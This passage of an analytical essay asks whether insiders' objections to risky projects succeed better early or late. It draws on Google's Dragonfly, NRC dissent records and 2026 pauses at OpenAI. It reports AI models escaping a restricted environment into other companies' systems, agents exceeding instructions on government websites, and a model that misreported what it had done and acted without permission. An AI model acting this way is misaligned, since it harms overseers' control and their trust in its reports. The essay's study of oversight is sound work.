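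The protest and the delay may have been decisive only in combination. Suppose Dragonfly would earn Google 100 million if Beijing approved it and nothing otherwise, and resignations and political trouble would cost 40 million either way. With an 80% chance of approval, continuing is worth 80 − 40 = 40 million. If the chance falls to 30%, continuing is worth 30 − 40 = −10 million, and Google should stop. Without the protest, continuing would be worth 30 million even at a 30% chance, so Google would carry on. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI systems, is consistent with this. It found that publicity, alliances, what the institution stands to lose and the available alternatives interact, and that protesters usually need several of these in their favour.

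Both chief executives supported their companies' projects, so their views cannot explain the difference. Pichai had wanted to return to China since at least 2016. But Google's leaders may have been less united than Microsoft's. Brin said he knew nothing about Dragonfly until the leak, and two people on the project suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's views to reassure them. Google had also publicly rejected Chinese censorship in 2010, so its critics could quote its own words. Nadella could defend the Army contract as consistent with what Microsoft had already told its employees.

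### Staff whose approval was required

Google's privacy team was entitled to review how the company used people's searches, a power that the employees who wrote the open letters lacked. The team could therefore complain that executives had broken a rule, without having to persuade anyone that censorship was wrong. Microsoft's protesters asked for an ethics board with enforcement powers, which suggests that they knew of no existing body that could block the contract.

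But the right to review Dragonfly had not helped Zunger in 2017. He also objected on privacy grounds, about 18 months before the leak, and executives bypassed him. The privacy team succeeded in 2018, when the project was much closer to launch. By then the whole company knew about Dragonfly, and senators were asking questions. Executives would have risked another public scandal if they had ignored the team again.

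The team's complaint was also narrower than Zunger's. He questioned whether Google could run the service in China without helping the government persecute people, while the team objected to the use of one set of data. Google could have reviewed the data properly and let the engineers continue. Instead, it withdrew the data and moved the engineers elsewhere, which suggests that executives were already losing confidence in the project or wanted a way to end it without admitting the protesters were right. The privacy dispute probably hastened Dragonfly's end, but it is hard to say whether the dispute alone would have ended the project.

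### Spending, publicity and contracts

Neither sunk costs nor nearness to completion explains the different outcomes. If 300 people worked on Dragonfly for the 18 months before the leak, Google had put in 450 person-years of labour, though the true figure is probably lower because the team grew over time. Even so, Google had probably spent more on Dragonfly by August 2018 than Microsoft had spent on the Army's headset in the three months before its employees objected. Dragonfly was also closer to completion. If either factor had been decisive, Google should have been less willing than Microsoft to give up its project.

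Microsoft was more committed in other ways. It had promised the Army a product and would have had to break that promise in public. Google had promised nothing to the public and could abandon Dragonfly by saying it had no plans to launch. The important commitment points in these two cases therefore seem to be the contract and the announcement, rather than the start of spending.

An announcement also makes it easier for staff to object, because many first hear about a project when the public does. While Dragonfly was secret, Google could have stopped it without embarrassment, but few employees knew enough to ask the company to do so. Microsoft's employees could organize a large protest once the contract was public, but by then the company was already bound by it. The leak gave Google's employees an unusual opportunity, because they all learned about Dragonfly before the company had publicly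 committed to it.

### Contract renewals

Employees who hear about a contract too late to prevent it may have another chance to end the work when it expires. In June 2018, after more than 4,000 employees signed a petition and a dozen engineers resigned, Google said it would leave Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI to analyse drone footage, when the contract ended in 2019, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has "Terminated"* and Human Rights Watch (2018). Google could do this without breaking its agreement with the Pentagon, whereas Microsoft's employees asked their company to cancel a contract that was three months old.

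A contract renewal reopens the decision, much as a change of president did for biological weapons in 1969, and managers can decline without paying a cancellation fee. Suppose a contract will bring in another 30 million in profit and would cost 20 million to cancel. Objectors would have to show more than 50 million in harm to justify cancelling it, but only more than 30 million to justify refusing a second contract on the same terms. However, the work they object to continues while they wait for the renewal.

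A new contract can also be much more valuable than the old one. If the second contract in this example would bring in 300 million, objectors would need to show six times as much harm as they needed to cancel the first. Microsoft had a chance to reconsider in 2021, when the Army was ready to move from development to production. It could have refused the production contract without paying a cancellation fee, but it would have given up as much as $22 billion in sales.

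## AI company staff and OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of rival AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems would soon take over designing better AI systems, and that progress would then become too fast for people to understand or control.

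Three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training, and in late September it announced a second pause. There is no public record of staff asking OpenAI for either pause, although the timing makes it look as if the employees got what they wanted. OpenAI's researchers do seem to have stopped the release of one model.

### What the signers wanted

Many of the signers were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the letter's language. Unlike the letters at Google and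 Microsoft, this one was therefore not a protest by staff against their managers.

Of the first 1,134 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 withheld their names, according to akrolsmir's copy. The total soon rose to 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison. An early tally in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed, based on LinkedIn estimates of the size of each workforce.

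The signers wanted the option to slow down later if necessary, but did not ask any company to do so at the time. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

The signatories' own comments were more varied. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought that people might urgently want an international slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, in the near future. Another OpenAI employee signed but was "not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball, who leads the company's long-term strategy work, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be needed but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

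The letter probably got much of its support because its request was modest. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the letter played down the danger. thezvi also wanted stronger language but thought fewer people would have signed.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the signers included people who ran the companies and "could just stop". The signers had tried to answer this in the letter, writing that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Advocates of the hydrogen bomb had made a similar argument about the Soviet Union in 1949.

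If the commitment point is the automation of AI research, the letter came early, because the companies believed this could be close but had not achieved it. The letter came late for the models they were already training or selling, but the signers made no request about those. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore endorse the letter without giving up any current project.

### OpenAI's first pause

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed security incidents. The first came after models under test broke out of a restricted environment and into other companies' systems. OpenAI described this pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The second came after a research model gained limited internet access and the company found that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites.

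OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model improves by trial and error, earning rewards for completing tasks well. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller ones to check its safeguards and the model's behaviour.

The two measures came at different stages of commitment, since the two-week halt interrupted training that had already begun, while the hold came before the large run had started. Holding back a run that has not started is usually cheaper, because the company can use the computers for something else and has no partly trained model to maintain. But a halt during training need not waste what the company has spent, since it can normally save the model and resume later. A pause is thus a much smaller concession than the cancellation that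 Google's employees wanted for Dragonfly.

OpenAI reported that the pause caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the July incident and early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra was dangerously good at hacking. Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that these rules had already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. No employee had to win an argument about Astra for that commitment to apply.

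OpenAI only partly followed the rule, since it continued smaller training runs and some work on Astra. On the day it announced the pause, it also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that writes its own pause condition can change it when it begins to matter, though OpenAI said it was raising its standards.

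One of the new procedures gave staff more power to interrupt training. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to continue, unlike on the eve of the Challenger launch. But the procedure covers only specific alarms from the monitoring system, so it would not help a researcher who thinks the company should not train the model at all.

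Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example. It said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman said the whole industry would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Competition therefore did not rule out every pause, though two weeks is too short to show whether a company would accept falling far behind.

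### The release of GPT-6 Astra and a resignation at Anthropic

OpenAI slowed the release of Astra on 7 August because of the model's hacking ability. On 1 September it said it would soon release the model widely but would at first limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had to convince investors that their businesses were growing while assuring governments that their models were safe.

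OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the pause. Any objections to the model after that date came when customers were already using it.

Three days later, Pachocki warned in a published essay that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend. As chief scientist, Pachocki had far more say over OpenAI's research than most of the July signers. His warning came after the release of GPT-6 Astra but before the company's next training run.

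On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving the company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted his view that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Unlike Joseph Rotblat, who agreed to hide his reasons when he left the atomic bomb project in 1944, Coxon gave his reasons publicly, so his former colleagues could respond.

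Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But he believed the company was trying its best, and he stayed.

Coxon objected to the race between the companies rather than to one training run or release, so the timing of his objection cannot be compared with a single point of commitment. He also did not ask Anthropic for a particular change when he announced his departure. Amodei later published an essay urging the industry to slow down, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). There is little basis for crediting Coxon with the essay, because Amodei had already signed the July letter and Anthropic had called in early June for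 a global mechanism for pausing AI development.

The signers of the July letter had asked the US government for help, but its leaders opposed a slowdown and saw it as a danger in itself. On the day Coxon announced his departure, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not. Later that month, President Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

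### The second pause

On 25 September OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to pause again as AI developed and new problems emerged.

This condition was vague because OpenAI did not say which safeguards it needed or name an outsider to check them, so the company itself would decide when it was confident enough. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, six days after the announcement, but did not say so publicly until 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It is unclear whether the resumed work included the large run that OpenAI had kept on hold in August.

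By then, OpenAI had barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models and fixed weaknesses it found by testing its own defences. However, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reported that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the groups that it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

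### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributed the decision to concerns the company's researchers had raised. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that they had raised them during internal testing and that OpenAI had been aiming for an October launch. Beaumont called the decision a delay, but Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would focus on making later models safer.

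Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to continue a task without asking permission. Jain had also signed the July letter, but this time she was judging a specific model and had its test results.

The researchers objected after the training run had produced a model ready for testing but before its release, so they were late if training marks OpenAI's commitment and early if release does. The launch was only days or weeks away, so a strong completion effect should have made OpenAI reluctant to give it up. The researchers' success is therefore some evidence that being close to launch does not always protect a project from objections.

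Several things made this an easier case than most. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it could hold back the new model and still have one to offer customers. It could also apply much of what it had learned to later models. The announcement came three days after the second pause and a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump in Washington, when another incident would have been especially embarrassing. The company also employed people to test its models, so their concerns reached managers as part of the normal process. This fits the laboratory finding that people are less likely to ignore bad news when reporting it is part of the messenger's job.

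It is not known exactly what the researchers asked for. They may have recommended cancellation, or reported poor test results and left the decision to Jain and other managers. If they wanted OpenAI to hold the model back, they fully succeeded. If they only supplied the evidence, they influenced the outcome but were not objectors as Google's privacy team was.

### Whether staff had asked for the pauses

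| What OpenAI stopped or postponed in 2026 | Commitment point | Known objection from staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, for two weeks in the summer | During training | None |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, still on hold on 18 August | Before the run | None |
| The release of Astra, slowed on 7 August | Before release | None |
| Training of its most advanced models, from late September to 1 October | During training | None |
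| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September | Before release | Researchers raised concerns during testing |

The July letter is a poor explanation for the first pause, because its signers had not asked for one. It may also have come too late. OpenAI stopped some uses of its most advanced models in research immediately after the July incident, and Altman said in late July that the incident had forced the company to pause training. According to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI did not answer journalists who asked when the slowdown had begun. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure how much of it came before the letter.

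By August, researchers were worried. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted Dan Shipper, the head of another technology company, as saying there was "a lot of real concern internally" at the AI companies. But he did not say that any researchers had asked for a pause.

Pachocki's essay, published 19 days before the second pause, is the closest thing to a request for it, and he had enough authority to bring a pause about. But the essay was about how long the whole industry could keep scaling at full speed, and OpenAI linked the pause to a new incident. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dated that incident to 20 September, two weeks after the essay. Pachocki may have argued for a pause inside the company in the following days, but there is no public evidence that he did.

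OpenAI staff could have made requests in private, and they may yet describe them to reporters, as early objectors to Dragonfly did. But the company credited its researchers when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it did not credit them for either pause. The incidents alone are also enough to explain the pauses, much as the loss of Challenger was enough to explain why NASA grounded the shuttle.

It was also unusually hard to separate objectors from managers. Pachocki signed the July letter and then presented the first pause to journalists. Perhaps OpenAI paused training because its leaders already shared many of their researchers' worries, in which case staff may have influenced them over years of ordinary conversation. Such influence would be valuable, but outsiders cannot trace it to an objection made on a particular date.

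### Influence over company policy

By October researchers had clearer successes on politics than on training. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported on 2 October that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry. Some researchers had openly criticized the group after it received earlier donations but before it received this one, so Brockman could decline to give more without having to recover what he had already given.

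Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that the pace of its technology's progress ultimately drove the company's positions. Public anger about AI had grown too, and the companies may have decided to shape regulation they could no longer prevent.

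The researchers' bargaining power came partly from their scarcity. In 2025 companies had competed for the most sought-after ones with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to take safety seriously to keep them. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, which supports the view that managers were listening to them.

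On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. It is not clear whether any of them had objected to a project, so this is not evidence that the company punished dissent. The firings may still have made other employees more careful about what they said.

### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of both companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. The report was based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

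These employees were objecting at different stages of the company's commitment. Some want to keep a finished model unreleased, which is an objection made after training but before release, and the company can agree and still use the model. Others want no new models, so they are objecting before the next training run, and the company would have to give up far more if it agreed. Mills did not report how many staff held each view, or whether those who wanted training to stop had formally asked for it.

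Waiting until a model's release to object may also be too late. A model can do harm before then, as happened in July, when one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The company may also have come to depend on the model by then. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and other work, though it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Someone who objects only when a model is about to reach customers may find that much of the company already relies on it.

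Anthropic similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Several employees were not reassured and told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Some feared that executives would put profits first. After Anthropic's record stock market debut, Amodei had promised that the company would not speed up training or deployment until it was confident enough of safety and human control. The New Voice of Ukraine noted that both companies had meanwhile kept developing more powerful systems.

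It has also become less clear who at OpenAI decides whether to stop. The company has split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Senior people within its product teams now assess those risks, and OpenAI has not said who they are. They may know the models better than a separate team would, but they are also more closely tied to the launches that an objector might want to delay.

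## Whether the cases show that timing decides the outcome

In the cases from the Bristol hospital to OpenAI, early objections did no better than late ones. The table lists the cases by how far each project had gone, from proposal to use. It leaves out people who asked nobody in authority to change anything, such as Joseph Rotblat when he left Los Alamos in 1944. "Outside rival" means any competitor who might have gained if the organization had held back.

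| Objection | Last commitment point passed | Evidence at the time | Who decided | Outside rival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company staff, July 2026 | Proposal | Moderate | US government | China | No result yet |
| Compton's panel on the hydrogen bomb, September 1945 | Funding (small) | Weak | US government | Possibly the Soviet Union | Partial: little work followed |
| Oppenheimer's committee, October 1949 | Funding (small) | Moderate | Truman | Soviet Union | Failed |
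| Zunger on Dragonfly, 2017 | Funding | Moderate | Google executives | Baidu | Failed |
| Oppenheimer's committee, late 1950 | Public announcement | Strong | US government | Soviet Union | Failed |
| Google staff on Project Maven, 2018 | Contract | Moral | Google executives | Other suppliers | Succeeded at renewal |
| Microsoft staff, February 2019 | Contract and announcement | Moral | Nadella | Other suppliers | Failed |
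| Franck Report, June 1945 | Construction | Weak | Truman and advisers | Japan, later the Soviet Union | Failed |
| Ray and Miller on the booster joint, 1977–79 | Construction | Moderate | NASA managers | None | Failed |
| Dick on Shoreham, January 1985 | Construction | Weak | Federal regulators | None | Failed |
| Google staff and privacy team on Dragonfly, late 2018 | Construction | Strong | Google executives | Baidu | Succeeded |
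| Szilard's petition, July 1945 | Readiness | Moral | Truman (never saw it) | Japan, later the Soviet Union | Failed |
| Science advisers on biological weapons, 1966 | Readiness | Strong | Johnson and McNamara | Soviet Union | Failed |
| Science advisers on biological weapons, 1969 | Readiness | Strong | Nixon | Soviet Union | Succeeded |
| Meselson and the State Department on toxins, early 1970 | Readiness | Political | Nixon | Soviet Union | Succeeded |
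| OpenAI researchers on GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Readiness | Strong | OpenAI managers | Other AI companies | Succeeded, if they asked for this |
| Bristol hospital staff, 1986–95 | Use | Weak, later strong | Hospital leaders | None | Succeeded after nine years |
| Brin on Google's first Chinese search engine, by 2010 | Use | Moral | Google's leaders | Baidu | Succeeded, with other causes |
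| Boisjoly's memo, July 1985 | Use | Strong | Thiokol's vice-president | None | Partial: an understaffed task force |
| Thiokol engineers, January 1986 | Use | Moderate | Thiokol and NASA managers | Possible second supplier | Failed |

"Moral" means that the two sides mostly disagreed about whether the work was right, and "political" that the argument was about the president's credibility.

Nineteen of these objections have a known result. Of the six made before construction, one fully succeeded and one partly succeeded. Of the thirteen made later, six fully succeeded and one partly succeeded. If timing made no difference, early objections would do at least this badly by chance about one time in four. The gap also depends on debatable classifications. For example, Google had almost finished building Dragonfly by late 2018 but had not announced it, so the protest could count as early. In that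 case, two of seven early objections and five of twelve later ones would have fully succeeded.

The strength of the evidence seems to matter more than timing. None of the seven objections with weak or moderate evidence fully succeeded, compared with four of the seven whose evidence was strong, at least by the end. Hindsight may explain part of this pattern, because anyone who rates the evidence now already knows who won. Rivals explain less than one might expect, since six of the seven full successes came despite a rival.

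Several projects appear twice, so an earlier objection can be compared with a later one to the same project. The science advisers lost on biological weapons in 1966 and won in 1969, although the weapons were ready both times. On Dragonfly, the early objection failed and the later one succeeded. But such pairs can never show an early success followed by a late failure, because people stop objecting to a project once it has been cancelled.

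### Why famous cases understate early success

The whole table has a similar gap, because early objections that succeed rarely lead to an inquiry or a written history. This can distort the comparison between early and late objections.

Suppose insiders object to 200 bad projects, half of them early and half late. Early objections succeed 60% of the time and late ones 20%. Historians hear of only 5% of the early successes, because nobody outside the organization knew about those projects, but they hear of half of the other cases.

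| | Real successes | Real failures | Recorded successes | Recorded failures | Success rate in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 | 40 | 3 | 20 | 13% |
| Late | 20 | 80 | 10 | 40 | 20% |

Early objections are three times as successful in reality, but they look less successful to anyone who reads the histories.

In general, if the true success rate is p, and historians record a share s of successes and a share f of failures, then

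recorded successes ÷ recorded failures = p ÷ (1 − p) × s ÷ f.

Missing history could overturn the result in the table if early successes are much less likely to become known than early failures. Leaving out partial successes, early objectors succeeded once and failed four times, while late objectors succeeded six times and failed six times. If late successes and failures are equally likely to become known, the true success rates are equal when an early success is a quarter as likely to become known as an early failure. If it is a tenth as likely, the true early success rate is about 71%, against 50% for late objections. Neither ratio seems far-fetched for projects that are dropped in a meeting. The cases are therefore compatible with a large advantage for early objections, though they provide no evidence of one.

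### Why early objections could look too successful

A complete list of projects would create the opposite problem, because it would include many weak proposals that organizations drop early whether or not anyone objects. An insider who objected to one of these can appear to have stopped it.

Suppose an organization has 100 weak proposals and 100 strong ones, and an insider objects to all of them. At each review, managers ignore the objections and drop 80% of the weak projects and 10% of the strong ones. At the first review they drop 90 of the 200 projects, or 45%. Only 20 of the 110 survivors are weak. At the second review, after the money has been committed, managers drop 16 weak projects and nine strong ones, which is 25 of the 110, or 23%. Early objections look about twice as successful as late ones, although no objection had any effect and managers were equally willing to drop projects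 at both reviews.

Early objectors may also ask for less. Someone who sees a draft can ask for another test or a rewritten paragraph, which takes the organization little effort. After a launch, the only useful request may be to withdraw the product. If a researcher counts every granted request as an equal success, early objectors will seem more persuasive than they are. Late objectors sometimes settle for less too, so a fair comparison has to account for what each person asked for.

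### Records of formal dissent

Some organizations keep records of objections regardless of how they turn out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has two procedures that correspond closely to early and late objections. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) explains that staff use the "non-concurrence process" to object to a draft document and a "differing professional opinion" to object to a position the agency has already adopted. The agency commits when it adopts the position, so an objection can be early even if it concerns a reactor that has been running for decades.

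*Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, an NRC presentation for employees, states that raising differing views "as early as possible" is critical to decision-making. Staff do use the early procedure more. They filed 67 non-concurrences, compared with 23 differing professional opinions, between the start of 2014 and August 2018, according to the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), but these figures do not include outcomes.

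The best information about outcomes is old. For NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), a panel reviewed all 47 cases filed since 1994 to find people who deserved recognition. These cases predate the agency's uniform procedure for drafts. The panel shortlisted 16, dropped three as not significant enough, and found that six of the remaining filers had already received adequate recognition. It recommended letters of commendation for five others and awards for two, whose objections it said had changed and improved regulatory decisions. At least two of the 47 objections (4%) therefore had an effect, but the true number could be much higher because the panel was not counting successes.

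Later reviews leave the same gap. The NRC (2014) reported that staff had filed 28 differing professional opinions since 2004 and that managers had decided 24 of them, but not how many they decided in the filer's favour. *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2010) could not establish how many non-concurrences existed. The auditors searched the agency's document system several times, found 20 from the previous three years and thought there might be more. They also found two definitions of success, neither of which required a decision to change. Some filers thought they had succeeded if managers considered their view, while some of the managers who signed the documents thought it was enough that someone had raised it.

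In surveys, people who objected late seem to have felt better heard. In 2013 only 32% of surveyed staff who had filed non-concurrences said managers had fully considered their views before deciding, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Among people who had filed differing professional opinions, the later procedure, seven out of nine said so. But the NRC sent that second survey only to the 12 filers who still worked there, so it missed anyone who had left in frustration. The procedures also differ in who reviews the objection. A panel, usually of three people, examines a differing professional opinion, whereas the manager responsible for a draft normally answers a non-concurrence while trying to keep the document on schedule. The late objectors may have felt better heard because they had a panel, and a panel could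 examine early objections too.

Formal records also miss most early successes. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year and says informal conversations settle the vast majority of disagreements. According to Harrison, managers and staff agreed that the number of views resolved this way is "not measurable". A non-concurrence is usually an objection that has already failed informally, so we could infer little about early objections in general from a low success rate for non-concurrences.

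Some objections are never made. A study of reprisals, which the agency released in another *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), describes a 2015 survey in which about 15% of employees were unwilling to use the formal procedures. Of these, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. If the people with the most serious objections are also the most afraid, objections will look weaker in the records than they are.

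Some formal objections are complaints that an agency is too strict, not warnings about danger. In 2017 NRC inspectors reported five violations at the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska, and a staff member objected that none of the five broke a rule. A review panel agreed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*. A study of whether insiders can stop dangerous projects would have to separate such complaints from warnings that an agency is too lenient.

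Despite these gaps, a researcher could learn more from the existing files. The NRC publishes summaries of its decisions on differing professional opinions, and its non-concurrence form has boxes to show whether the employee ended up agreeing, continued to object, or accepted some changes while still objecting. An employee's view may change because a manager was persuasive or because the employee gave up, so the researcher would need to compare the draft with the final document to measure whether the objection succeeded. Employees also choose whether their form becomes public, and those who lost may be more eager to publish.

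### Projects ended at each review

Companies that develop drugs or other products review their projects in stages and cancel some at each stage. Counts of these cancellations include quiet ones that histories leave out. But the counts do not show whether an employee's objection made any difference, because a drug company may stop a project when a trial fails, a competitor gets there first or the money runs out. Companies would also have a high rate of early cancellation if they simply weeded out weak projects first, as in the example above.

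Weapons cancellations pose the same difficulty. Spinney counted only one major cancellation between 1983 and 1987, that of the anti-aircraft gun. It would count as a success for insiders only if there were evidence that they had asked for it and influenced the decision. A single cancellation also cannot show whether programmes are easier to stop before production than after it.

Organizations with dissent procedures rarely seem to measure results either. Harrison used a consultant's comparison of NASA, the aviation and drug regulators, and the drug company Pfizer. The three government agencies had no performance measures for their procedures apart from survey questions.

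### A study that could test the claim

A better study would record every objection when someone makes it, before anyone knows the result. Each entry would give the date, the last commitment point the project had passed, the change the objector wanted, the evidence and the person who could grant the request. Researchers would check later whether the change happened and why. They would also need to collect informal objections, perhaps by asking a random sample of staff each month whether they had raised a concern. Staff would have to trust that their managers could not see the answers.

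People who don't know how the project turned out should rate the strength of the evidence. Without such ratings, even a complete record could mislead, as these invented figures show.

| Evidence | Early objections that succeed | Late objections that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 16 of 80 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Strong | 12 of 20 (60%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |
| All | 28 of 100 (28%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

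Late objections succeed more often overall, but only because more of them rest on strong evidence. When the evidence is equally good, early objections succeed more often. Someone who already has strong evidence should therefore object at once. Someone with weak evidence faces a harder choice, since they might find strong evidence by waiting, which would raise their chance of success from 20% to 45%.

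In March 2026 the NRC introduced a screening tool that ranks each formal objection by its importance for safety, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The rankings would help researchers compare objections of similar importance, but they would still have to rate the evidence for each one separately, because a severe danger can be poorly documented. The agency also cut its target for resolving a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, so researchers should not simply pool cases from before and after the change.

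The study would need a comparison group of projects to which nobody objected. Suppose that before a contract is signed, managers drop 40% of proposals that attract an objection and 30% of similar proposals that do not. After the contract is signed, they drop 15% and 2%. In this example, early objections are followed by cancellation more often, but late ones raise the chance of cancellation more, by 13 percentage points compared with 10. The projects in the two groups would have to be about equally promising, since insiders are more likely to object to bad ones.

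One organization would probably not produce enough cases to test whether timing matters. Suppose objecting late lowers the chance of success from 50% to 33%, about what the moderate sunk-cost effect found in laboratories would imply. Researchers would need roughly 130 early and 130 late objections of similar strength to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. NRC staff filed about five differing professional opinions a year from 2014 to 2017, so collecting even 130 would take more than 25 years. Nuclear News reported that staff now use the two procedures about ten times a year or less in total. Several agencies or companies would have to keep records in the same way and combine them.

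Even then, people who object early may differ from those who wait. They may be more senior or less afraid, for example. An organization could reduce this problem by randomly choosing when to invite objections. It would ask staff for concerns just before signing the main contract on half of its minor projects, and just after signing on the other half. Staff could still object at any other time, because it would be wrong to hold back a safety warning for the sake of an experiment. The results would apply best to low-stakes projects and less well to bombs or spacecraft.

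A large AI project could also supply some of the data if its managers planned for this from the start. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the US government might run a single project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. She proposes a channel for resolving and recording objections from technical staff, who could use a representative to stay anonymous. She also proposes formal checkpoints at which the project would have to show that it was safe to continue. If managers logged each objection against the last checkpoint passed, researchers would not have to decide afterwards what counted as early. But a single project would provide only a few decisions to compare, and the government might keep the records secret.

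## When AI company staff should press for a pause

AI company staff who want a pause have no such study to help them decide when to press for one. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety progress by January was too slow. Nobody has reported that a staff objection led to the decision. But Anthropic made the decision before the training run began, when stopping is cheapest and nobody can yet test the model.

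### The commitment points of an AI model

A leading model passes through at least seven points in its development, and after each one its developer has more to lose by stopping. The order of these points varies because companies test models both during and after training, and often use them internally while testing continues.

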